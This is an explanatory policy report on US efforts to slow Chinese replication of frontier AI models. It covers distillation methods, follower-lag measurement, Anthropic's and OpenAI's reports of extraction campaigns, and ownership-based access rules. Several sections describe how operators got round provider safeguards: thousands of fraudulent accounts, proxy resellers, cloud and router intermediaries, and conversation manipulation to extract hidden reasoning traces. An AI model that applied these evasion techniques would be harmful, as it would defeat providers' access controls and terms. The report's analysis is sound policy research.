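# Policies to raise the cost of replicating US frontier AI capabilities

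## What can a rival copy from, and what is follower lag?

Frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, come mostly from a few US companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba tend to match each American advance some months later, and several have been accused of training on American models' output without permission. US companies and officials want to make catching up slower and more expensive. Companies refuse service to customers under Chinese control, use their terms of service to forbid training competing models on the replies customers buy, and hide or shorten the reasoning their models write before answering. A fourth measure, mainly a proposal, is for US developers to release fewer models that anyone can download.

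### Answers, reasoning and weights

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that are set during training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. The owner of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests and receive replies. The owner of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. Once the weights are published, the developer can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, as AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

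A follower can copy from a model's answers, reasoning traces and weights. Answers are the easiest to get, since any paying customer can prompt a closed model and store its answers.

A reasoning trace is the step-by-step text a model writes before it answers. Owners usually hide the full trace from users, according to the *Issue Brief* (2026) of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large US developers. An experiment in *The Distillation Game* (2026) suggests why. It trained copies of Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model from Meta. A copy trained only on questions and final answers solved 3.4% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, while copies trained on traces from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI models solved 52 to 55%. The gap was much smaller on MATH, a harder set of competition problems, where the copy trained on questions and answers solved 11% and those trained on traces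 solved 12 to 16%. The original model had scored about 1% on each set, so part of the large GSM8K gain may come from learning to write out a solution at all.

A rival can copy the most from a model's weights. Someone who holds a teacher's weights can read its internal activations and the probability it assigns to every possible next word, and developers use both when they copy their own models. A covert copier working through an API sees only the finished text. A follower can also continue training the downloaded model instead of copying it, which saves the cost of building one from scratch.

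### Distillation, step by step

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger one, the teacher. Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The Frontier Model Forum calls distillation adversarial when the copier works covertly or indirectly, often in breach of the owner's terms. DeepSeek published a complete recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on its reasoning model R1. The company was distilling its own model, but an unauthorised copier would follow much the same steps.

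1. Choose prompts. DeepSeek's team gathered mostly mathematics and programming problems, because a computer can check the answers. It added writing, translation and factual questions.
2. Collect the teacher's outputs. For each reasoning problem the team drew several responses from an intermediate version of R1.
3. Filter them. The team kept only correct responses and threw out traces that mixed languages or were hard to read. About 800,000 samples remained, averaging some 5,400 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one).
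4. Fine-tune the student, which means continuing to train an existing model until it reproduces the samples. The team made two to three passes over the data with each of six open-weight models, from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families.

Besides imitating a teacher model's answers, a copier can have the teacher invent practice problems or grade a student model's attempts. The grades can be used for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever led to the rewarded ones. A copier can still get these grades when the teacher's reasoning is hidden. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek of using the company's Claude model as a grader in this way.

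DeepSeek's team also tested whether a student model could do as well without a teacher. It trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, by reinforcement learning alone, for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, programming and science problems. It trained another copy on the 800,000 samples, with no reinforcement learning. The scores below are percentages of problems solved on a single try, with R1's for comparison.

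| Test | 32B, reinforcement learning alone | 32B, distilled from R1 | R1 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0 | 72.6 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics problems) | 91.6 | 94.3 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 | 65.9 |

The distilled copy scored higher on every benchmark, by 26 points on AIME and by 3 on MATH-500, where both copies were already near the maximum score. DeepSeek's team concluded that a small model improves more through distillation from a stronger model than through reinforcement learning at this scale, which takes enormous computing power and may still not match distillation.

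It is much less clear how far this carries over to a rival copying an American frontier model. The student was small, at 32 billion parameters. The same team found that reinforcement learning did little for its smallest models but, on its own, raised its 671-billion-parameter model from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME. Distillation may therefore help less for developers training at full scale, who are the ones US policymakers worry about. DeepSeek also owned the teacher, so the team had complete traces, could run as many queries as it liked and faced no attempts to ban it. Distillation moved the student towards R1's level, but the student still scored below R1 on every test, and the team wrote that going further may take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, argues that policymakers should establish how much distillation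 contributes before they adopt new restrictions.

### Measuring follower lag

Follower lag is the time between a leader's release of a capability and a follower's release of a model that matches it. A match is hard to define, and researchers handle this in three ways.

The simplest way to measure the gap is to compare models' scores on benchmarks (standard tests) on a given day. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one index, and between January and May 2026 it found the best open-weight models 8 points below the best closed ones. A gap in points is hard to convert into time. OpenAI took more than eight months to gain roughly eight points, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, yet Epoch AI's estimate of the lag over the same period was four months.

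The four-month figure comes from release dates. For each day, the method takes the follower's best model, finds the last date on which the leader had nothing better, and counts the days between the two dates. Epoch AI used a version of this method to compare the United States and China, and found that China had lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The longest lag was for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and no Chinese model passed until May 2024.

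Lag estimates based on release dates depend on what counts as a match. Epoch AI's four-month estimate treats an open-weight model as matching an older closed model unless the closed model was significantly better. Requiring the open-weight model to score strictly higher raises the estimate to six months. Scores also jump from one release to the next, so a follower's score usually falls between those of two of the leader's models. The blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that one can measure the lag from the leader's model just above the follower, measure it from the one just below, or compare smooth trend lines fitted to each side's scores.

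Government testers prefer to run both sides' models on the same tasks under the same limits, then look up when the leader released the model that performed most like the follower's. AISI gave models 70 cybersecurity tasks, with five attempts at each and a fixed token budget. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has far fewer such simulations than short tasks.

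The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, does the matching with a statistical model borrowed from school examinations. It assumes that an AI model of capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = σ(θ − δ),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. CAISI fitted this to 35 models and 16 benchmarks, which gave each model a single capability value to plot against its release date. DeepSeek V4 Pro, tested in April 2026, came out level with GPT-5, then about eight months old. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had selected for its own report, the same model looked level with US models two months old.

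Such discrepancies are common. *How far behind are open models?* puts open models four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to 10 months behind on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. A plausible reason, also given by Epoch AI, is that open-weight developers tune harder for the public tests. The lag also depends on the skill tested. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that when Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it rose above Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in a ranking of front-end coding (building the visible part of websites). But UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the most recent frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. A lag figure is therefore almost useless without the tasks tested and the definition of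 a match.

All three methods measure lag from a public release, which makes the follower look closer than it is. Leading companies sometimes hold back their best models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Suppose a US company finishes a model in January, uses it internally and puts it on sale in June, and a Chinese model matches it in December. The measured lag is six months, but the Chinese developer is 11 months behind. For the first five of those months, outsiders could not query the US model and so had nothing to copy. Chinese developers may also hold models back, which would make the measured lag too long, but Epoch AI expects its own estimate of the gap between open and closed models to be too low.

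### Dearer is not the same as later

A measure can raise a follower's costs without lengthening its lag. The 800,000 samples in DeepSeek's recipe, for example, contain about 4.3 billion tokens. In spring 2026 OpenAI charged $4.50 per million output tokens for GPT-5.4 mini, one of its cheaper models, and at that price the whole set would cost about $19,000. If the teacher model were ten times as expensive and the copier discarded three out of four responses, the total would still be under $800,000. Axios describes DeepSeek as having raised billions, so it could pay a large surcharge on every token without being delayed.

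Banning accounts runs into the same problem. Anthropic describes resellers who replace each banned account with a new one, and says that MiniMax, another Chinese developer, redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. The bans presumably cost somebody money, but there is little sign in that episode that they caused much delay. Anthropic maintains that distillation lets competitors acquire capabilities in a fraction of the time that independent development would take. If so, a complete cut-off would cause real delay, but Anthropic is an interested party and does not quantify the fraction.

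Higher costs cause delay when a developer cannot quickly buy a substitute for what it lacks. It may have to discover a training method for itself, need chips it cannot import, or spend months collecting data because of volume limits. Even then, the slowest step determines the release date, so losing a month of API access may not delay a developer that is already waiting for chips.

It helps to ask which of a follower's inputs each measure affects. The main inputs are training data, the search for methods that work, and compute (chips and the time to run them).

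| Measure | Training data | Search for methods | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing Chinese-controlled customers | Yes: cuts off answers, visible traces and grading | Partly: makes the model harder to study or to use as a research assistant | Slightly: data generation and grading move to the follower's own chips |
| Banning training on outputs | Yes, where the ban holds | No: customers can still study the model | Slightly: the follower has to generate its own data |
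| Hiding reasoning | Partly: removes traces, leaves answers | Yes: conceals how the model works through a problem | Indirectly: the student must find the steps by reinforcement learning |
| Releasing fewer open-weight models | Yes: removes a teacher that nobody can switch off | Yes: leaves fewer designs to inspect | Yes: removes a ready-made base to build on |

A "yes" in the table does not show how large the effect is. Four of DeepSeek's six student models started from Alibaba's Qwen models and only two from Meta's Llama, so a Chinese developer who loses access to American weights may be able to use Chinese ones instead. None of the four measures limits how many chips a Chinese developer can buy. Export controls are meant to do that, and Anthropic argues that chip access and distillation are connected because large-scale distillation requires advanced chips.

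The test for each measure is how many months it adds to follower lag, weighed against the revenue US companies give up, the openness their users lose and the research outsiders can no longer do. Counts of banned accounts and estimates of a copier's extra spending matter only to the extent that the bans and the spending lengthen the lag.

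## How much of China's AI progress comes from US model outputs?

Anti-copying measures can remove only the gains that come from copying. Cutting off access to US model outputs could add many months to follower lag if those outputs account for most of Chinese developers' recent gains, but even a perfect block would add little if they account for only a small part. US companies have published considerable evidence that Chinese developers collect these outputs, but very little on how much the outputs help.

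### Allegations and counts

Accusations of distillation predate figures on its scale. In January 2025 David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had built its model on knowledge distilled from OpenAI's models, according to *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, by the policy researchers Wildeford and Bearman. On 12 February 2026 OpenAI warned US lawmakers that DeepSeek was using distillation to "free-ride" on American models, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). Lawfare reported that Google cited an attack of 100,000 queries on its Gemini models.

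On 23 February, Anthropic reported over 16 million exchanges with Claude (roughly, one request and its reply) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed them to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and published a count for each company. Anthropic linked the accounts to the developers through IP addresses, request metadata and the infrastructure the accounts used. In some cases, other firms had seen the same operators on their own platforms. Anthropic traced the metadata to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, it also compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public product roadmap.

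*America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a June letter to US lawmakers in which Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of a larger campaign. Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges through about 25,000 accounts in just over six weeks. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported even higher numbers. It covers seven Chinese developers and gives counts for five.

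| Anthropic's disclosure | Developer accused | Period of the traffic | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | MiniMax | Not stated | Over 13 million |
| February 2026 | Moonshot | Not stated | Over 3.4 million |
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | Not stated | Over 150,000 |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
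| September 2026 | Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| September 2026 | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| September 2026 | Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| September 2026 | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

Adding up the last column would be misleading because the two Alibaba periods overlap by five weeks and the others run from two weeks to three months. Every figure comes from the company that says it was the victim. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), by the US think tank SCSP, labels the February and June figures provider-reported allegations that nobody has independently verified. In September Anthropic again expressed high confidence in its attributions, but it said less than in February about how it had reached them.

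OpenAI followed on 30 September with *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. From early July, operators had manipulated conversations with OpenAI's models to obtain reasoning that the company keeps hidden, without breaking its encryption or getting into a database. OpenAI logged 16,000 extraction requests across 4,000 accounts (Downing 2026, *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*). It linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that it offered no hard evidence for the link. The 16,000 requests are far fewer than the millions Anthropic reported, though each successful one yields a reasoning trace as well as an answer.

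On July 22, Michael Kratsios, who leads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, to develop Kimi K3. He said Moonshot had an internal platform that switched between several access methods to avoid detection. *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Kratsios did not explain how the government knew this, and that Moonshot had not answered a request for comment.

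The dates make the Fable part of the accusation hard to believe. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, but US export controls then shut customers out until the end of the month, with Anthropic announcing their return on 30 June, according to Uren. Kimi K3 was already out when Kratsios wrote, so Moonshot would have had at most about six weeks, including the shutdown, to collect Fable's replies, train a 2.8-trillion-parameter model on them and release it. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert concluded in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that Fable 5, as a teacher, likely had no impact on K3.

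There is better evidence that Moonshot used Claude models in general. Anthropic says that Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days, and that it trained on reasoning extracted from some of the saved replies. Anthropic also says that the vast majority of the requests went to Opus, a less capable line than Fable. Kratsios may well have been right that Moonshot trained on Claude's outputs but wrong about which model it used.

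### What a campaign costs

Anthropic has not published token counts, so any price for these campaigns rests on an assumption. Suppose each of MiniMax's 13 million exchanges contained 5,000 tokens:

13,000,000 × 5,000 = 65 billion tokens.

In February 2026 Anthropic charged $25 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.6, then its best generally available model. At that rate, the campaign's 65 billion tokens would have cost about $1.6 million. This estimate is on the high side because some of the tokens would have been input, which cost $5 per million. MiniMax may also have paid less than the list price. According to Uren, Chinese customers can buy access to Claude through proxy resellers at 70 to 90% below official prices, which would reduce the total to between $160,000 and $490,000.

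The 5,000-token assumption may be too low. In an earlier Interconnects piece, *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. At that length, MiniMax would have collected 130 to 325 billion tokens, worth $3.3 million to $8.1 million at the Opus rate.

Wildeford and Bearman, using Epoch AI's data, estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic have spent $18 billion on computing for research and development since 2024, about 11,000 times the $1.6 million for the outputs. A single training run might be a fairer comparison, since the $18 billion covers two companies, many models and a lot of failed experiments. If one run cost $100 million, a figure chosen only for illustration, the outputs would add 1.6% to that cost, or about 8% on the highest token estimate.

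The outputs are cheap, but $1.6 million of them does not necessarily buy what $100 million of training buys, because MiniMax still needed a base model, chips and its own training process. The copier saves mainly on data it would otherwise have to commission. Beren (2026) explains in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* that American developers pay data companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor billions of dollars for experts who solve problems and write down their reasoning. If each worked solution cost $50, again for illustration, one million of them would cost $50 million.

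Sixty-five billion tokens is enough to matter. Lambert's team fine-tuned Olmo 3, a fully open American model, on about 20 billion tokens, and OpenThoughts 3, a public collection of reasoning examples, has about 10 billion according to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 7*. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to only 0.75 billion tokens at 5,000 tokens each, and Interconnects expected them to have a negligible effect on the company's next model.

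The part of that judgment about volume is now out of date. The 12.1 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in July were collected in two weeks and would contain about 60 billion tokens, nearly as many as MiniMax's whole campaign. But they came too late to explain DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI had already tested in April.

### What Chinese documents show

Chinese researchers often describe their use of American models openly. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, November 2026). It found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use. Chinese companies have built software to automate it, and specialist workers prepare the training material.

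In one paper in the review, from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with the cheaper GPT-4o mini and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In another, from April 2025, Alibaba researchers reported using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese, which they refined and scored before training smaller Qwen models. In a third, from February 2026, a team from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the food-delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for groups of AI agents working on programming problems, then used the plans to train a smaller model to organise such work. An earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found that military researchers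 were training domestic systems on outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models.

A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that training on US model outputs makes economic sense because a Chinese team short of computing power can have an American model answer a difficult question once, then reuse the answer as training material.

These documents are better evidence of how common distillation is than of how much it contributes to China's most capable models. The teacher models in Reuters' examples were mostly from the GPT-4 era, well behind the frontier by 2026, and the student models were mostly small and built for specific tasks. Companies competing at the frontier have less reason to publish what they take from a rival. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

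### The main reason, or one factor among several?

A US official told Reuters that Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with US models. The official was familiar with talks in Chengdu in July 2026, where US Commerce Department officials complained to Chinese regulators about the practice. In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency wrote in a joint advisory that distillation campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' AI development strategy, CyberScoop reported. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and said these companies had extracted billions of tokens since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

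The advisory does not fully support the official's claim, because a practice can be central to a company's strategy and still produce a modest share of its gains. The figure of "billions of tokens" does not establish that share either, since DeepSeek used that many just to distil its own model into smaller ones. In February, Anthropic made the more careful claim that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models.

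Researchers outside government who want a crackdown tend to make weaker claims than officials do. Wildeford and Bearman call for sanctions on the companies involved, yet describe the size of the capability transfer as "unclear and disputed" and credit Chinese developers with advances of their own. They argue that distillation makes those developers look more independent than they are, and may lead Americans to overestimate them. The think tank CNAS (2026) is more worried about the future. It argues that Chinese developers lock in gains with each generation of American models they distil, just as AI may be about to speed up AI research.

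Two anonymous people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disputed the American assessment when Reuters asked about it, calling distillation one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. People close to the accused companies have as much reason to understate distillation's role as American companies have to exaggerate it.

Beren, who works at the AI company Zyphra, argues on technical grounds that cutting Chinese developers off from US model outputs would not do much damage. Developers mostly use copied outputs early on, to give a model enough good examples that it sometimes solves a hard problem. The large gains come later, from reinforcement learning with answers a computer can check, where the model learns from its own attempts and another model's text is of little use. Developers can also skip the copied outputs, as DeepSeek did when it trained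 its largest model by reinforcement learning alone, or they can have a model attempt each problem many times and train on the correct attempts. Beren thinks the real bottlenecks are the variety of practice problems and the reliability of the checks, which each developer has to engineer for itself. If Chinese companies needed human-written data instead, China has plenty of experts to write it. Beren says Zyphra also trains on other models' outputs, which gives Beren a stake in the question.

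Lambert comes to a similar conclusion and thinks distillation is becoming less important as developers put more effort into reinforcement learning. The strongest model is often not the best teacher. But Lambert allows that copied outputs are probably very useful when a developer enters a field where American models are far ahead. The earlier Interconnects piece went further, arguing that when a developer has no training pipeline for a skill, a quick round of distillation can bring "massive performance boosts" and help it catch up much faster.

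Anthropic's September findings weaken one part of Beren's argument, that developers build practice problems and checks themselves. Anthropic found that Alibaba had used Claude to help develop its reinforcement learning environments, that Zhipu had Claude write tasks, solutions and tests, and that Xiaomi had it reconstruct developers' working environments from saved conversations. A company that lost access to Claude would lose this help along with the training text. Anthropic does not estimate how much time the help saved, and strong open-weight models may be able to do some of the same work.

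According to the US official, Chinese officials in Chengdu defended distillation as a standard way to develop AI and said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual-property theft, but they made no concrete commitments. In January 2026, eight Chinese government agencies published a package on AI in manufacturing that supports distillation, model training and fine-tuning. Reuters found no document in which the Chinese government tells companies to distil American models.

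The published evidence does not support the claim that distillation is the main reason for China's AI progress. SCSP shows that the US-China gap on Epoch AI's combined index had already shrunk from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, more than a year before Anthropic published its first counts of distillation. DeepSeek may have copied heavily from OpenAI in that period, as OpenAI alleged, but nobody has published figures showing how much. Distillation still seems to matter, since companies kept thousands of disguised accounts running to do it. A complete cut-off would most likely cause a temporary setback for developers that have come to rely on distillation, as Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts. The setback would probably be worst for independent developers such as Moonshot and milder for big technology companies with their own data.

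### Why counts cannot settle it

Many of the exchanges were not training data. Anthropic says DeepSeek and Moonshot passed their own customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers its replies, so part of their traffic came from a product they were selling. Anthropic also says Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges. Zhipu used most of its roughly 3 million exchanges in one ten-day period to clean up outputs it had already collected. Alibaba's accounts were used both to extract reasoning and to get ordinary help with research and engineering, and some also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

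Collecting data does not mean that a model learns from it. Researchers have repeatedly found that training on a particular teacher model's outputs made a student model worse, according to Interconnects. The ten-millionth coding exchange probably adds much less than the ten-thousandth. Anthropic found that distillation can deliver "significant uplift" in coding, reasoning and agentic work (carrying out long tasks with software tools) with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. If so, a count in the tens of millions is a poor measure of the gain. Anthropic has not published how large the uplift was or how few exchanges it took.

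The counts also leave out undetected campaigns and model outputs bought from third parties. SenseTime, another Chinese developer, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, and those conversations would have looked like normal use when they took place. Nobody has published comparable totals for OpenAI's or Google's models.

Some people point to Chinese models that introduce themselves as Claude. Lambert explains that a model picks up such phrases when they appear often in its training data. These introductions are decent evidence that the training data included Claude's outputs, but they don't show how much the model gained from those outputs.

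The missing piece is what the same developer would have achieved without the outputs. A controlled experiment could estimate this:

1. Take one base model, preferably a large one, and make several copies.
2. Train some copies on different amounts of a US model's output, say 100,000, one million and ten million exchanges. Train the others on the best substitute a Chinese developer could get, such as outputs from Chinese open-weight models or solutions written by experts.
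3. Give every copy the same reinforcement learning afterwards. An early advantage might disappear at this stage, which is what Beren's argument implies.
4. Compare the copies on private benchmarks, then measure how much more time and computing the substitute copies need to draw level.

The extra time in the last step measures how much US outputs contribute, in the same unit as follower lag. DeepSeek's comparison of two 32-billion-parameter models is the closest published result, but it tested distillation against reinforcement learning and never combined them. Anthropic could run the whole experiment on its own model's outputs without anyone else's permission, and its unpublished research may already contain part of the answer.

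Events may also provide a rougher test. In an April 2026 memo, Kratsios wrote that as defences improve, developers who build on distillation should have little confidence in their models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If he is right, Chinese developers should fall behind when access gets harder, especially in the skills they copied most. Anthropic's Mythos models are a good case to watch because the general public cannot use them and Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil them. If Chinese developers match Mythos about as quickly as they matched models they could query, copying probably hasn't contributed much to their progress.

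A longer delay would be harder to interpret, because Mythos might be a bigger step or the followers might be short of chips. Chinese developers can also keep learning from models they can still access. When Fable's safeguards hindered Zhipu's attempts to copy its cybersecurity skills, Zhipu's staff switched to Opus 4.6 and to another American company's leading model.

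## Who is barred from US models, and does the bar hold?

None of the Chinese developers that Anthropic accused of copying was entitled to a Claude account. Anthropic has never offered Claude in mainland China, and since September 2025 it has also refused Chinese-controlled companies elsewhere. The accused developers gained access anyway, so it is unclear whom these rules keep out.

### From barring places to barring owners

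The older rules restrict access by location. OpenAI's *Supported countries and territories* lists the places where the company supports use of its service. Anyone who uses the service elsewhere, or offers others access there, can lose their account.

OpenAI began enforcing its list of supported countries and regions more strictly in 2024. In June it emailed developers that it would block API traffic from unlisted places from 9 July. The list then covered 188 countries and regions, but not mainland China, Hong Kong or Macao, according to Yicai's *US OpenAI to Block Access to Its AI Tools in China*. It also left out Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to Caixin's *OpenAI Enforces Harsher API Restrictions on Unsupported Countries* (2024). Alibaba and Zhipu posted notices inviting the affected developers to switch to their models, BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported.

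Blocking traffic from China does not stop a Chinese company from connecting through a subsidiary in a supported country. Anthropic gave this as its reason for adding an ownership rule in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (4 September 2025). The rule bars organisations, wherever they operate, whose owners put them under "control from jurisdictions where our products are not permitted", including any entity "more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions".

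Anthropic's announcement names only China, but the rule applies to every region Anthropic does not support, and RTÉ also listed Russia, North Korea and Iran. Anthropic argued that the law in such countries can force companies to share data or help intelligence services, regardless of what their staff want. It feared that their subsidiaries would use Claude to build applications for foreign militaries, or distil it to compete with American companies.

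Anthropic's current rules are broader than those it announced in 2025. According to Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026), they count ownership stakes held by people as well as companies, and they bar employees of companies registered in unsupported places even if those employees work in a supported one, such as an engineer in Berlin who works for a Beijing company. Russian media reported this as a new ban in November 2026, but Meduza compared the regional policy with the May version and found no changes.

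### The ownership test in practice

Suppose a holding company owns 60% of a software firm in Singapore, and Chinese companies own 70% of the holding company. One way to work out the indirect Chinese stake is to multiply the shares:

0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42.

At 42% Chinese ownership, the Singapore firm would pass a 50% test. The other method is to follow majority control up the chain. The holding company owns most of the Singapore firm, so it can outvote the other shareholders. Chinese companies own most of the holding company, so together they can decide how it votes. By this method the firm is Chinese-controlled, although its Chinese owners would receive only 42% of any dividends.

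The policy's wording supports following the chain of ownership. Its main clause is about control, and the 50% figure follows the word "includes", so it is one example of control, not the limit of the rule. The US Treasury treats indirect ownership similarly under its 50 percent rule, which extends sanctions to companies that sanctioned parties own. But Anthropic's announcement gives no formula for indirect stakes, so a customer could argue for multiplying the percentages along the chain.

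Control is harder to judge in other cases. If the Chinese 70% belongs to dozens of unconnected investors, perhaps none of them can direct the holding company. A joint venture split 50–50 falls short of "more than 50%", but the Chinese partner might still control it through the right to appoint its managers.

Anthropic also has to find out who the owners are. In the Singapore example, it would need reliable shareholder records for two companies, possibly in two countries. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require customers to cooperate with reasonable requests for information, including to verify their identity and how they use the service. A customer who conceals the holding company's owners may still pass these checks.

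### How the companies' rules differ

Anthropic would refuse the same Singapore firm because of its owners, but OpenAI's published country rule would let it buy access as long as it used the service in supported places. Google's Gemini API also had a list of supported regions in 2025, which did not include mainland China. Meta's Llama models are open-weight, so access rules can't stop Chinese developers from using the copies they already have.

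| Provider | Who cannot get access | Access through another business |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People and companies in unsupported places, those companies' employees abroad, and companies elsewhere under majority ownership or control from such places | Cloud customers face the same rules; resale needs Anthropic's approval |
| OpenAI | Anyone in an unsupported place | Since 20 November 2026, services that pass on direct access to its models need approval |
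| Google (Gemini API) | Anyone in an unsupported place | Google's cloud also sells Claude, under Anthropic's regional rules |
| Meta (Llama weights) | Nobody who already has a copy | Anyone with the weights can run the model for others, subject to the licence |
| Cloud platforms | For Claude, the customers Anthropic refuses | The platform handles the requests, and Anthropic may see little of them |

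Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell other developers' models through their cloud platforms. Anthropic's ownership rule also covers customers who use its models this way, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*, which cites the Financial Times, but Anthropic depends on the platforms to enforce it. Requests to Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service go to Amazon, and CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) says Amazon promises customers not to share their inputs or the model's outputs with its developer. Cloud companies also have less reason than Anthropic to be strict, because they earn money from many models, including DeepSeek's and Moonshot's, and do not need any one developer to stay ahead.

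Large Chinese companies seem to have used this gap. *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) described reports that Ant Group and ByteDance had accessed Claude through overseas entities and cloud services. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* named Microsoft's Azure as one of the services. Anthropic responded by stepping up detection and account closures.

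OpenAI's November rule covers another kind of intermediary, the model router, which gives software developers a single connection to many companies' models. Routers have many legitimate customers, but a router can send requests under its own credentials. CNAS points out that the model's owner then cannot tell a Chinese developer's traffic from anyone else's. The router's operator knows who the customer is but has had no duty to tell the model's owner. OpenAI now requires approved services to meet its safeguards and investigate suspected violations, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026). The rule is two weeks old, so it is too early to judge its effect.

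### Identity checks and account bans

Anthropic introduced know-your-customer checks for some Claude users in April 2026. Depending on the case, it asks for a government identity document and a selfie. Unauthorised resale or access from an unsupported place can trigger a check.

A passport is a poor test of eligibility under Anthropic's rules, because it shows nationality, while the rules depend on location, employer and ownership. A Chinese citizen working for an American company in California is eligible, but an American working there for a Beijing company is not. Anthropic's checks have had inconsistent results. *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes one user whose Chinese passport Anthropic accepted before revoking access, and another who passed a check on 31 October but lost the account after a second check on 12 November. Other users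 kept their accounts after showing Chinese passports. These cases are self-reported, and Anthropic had not published totals for the checks by mid-November.

Anthropic may not be able to sort its customers by nationality. In June 2026 the US government ordered it to stop foreign nationals from using two of its models. Anthropic suspended both models for every customer instead of trying to identify the foreign nationals, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Its identity checks were then about two months old and covered only some users.

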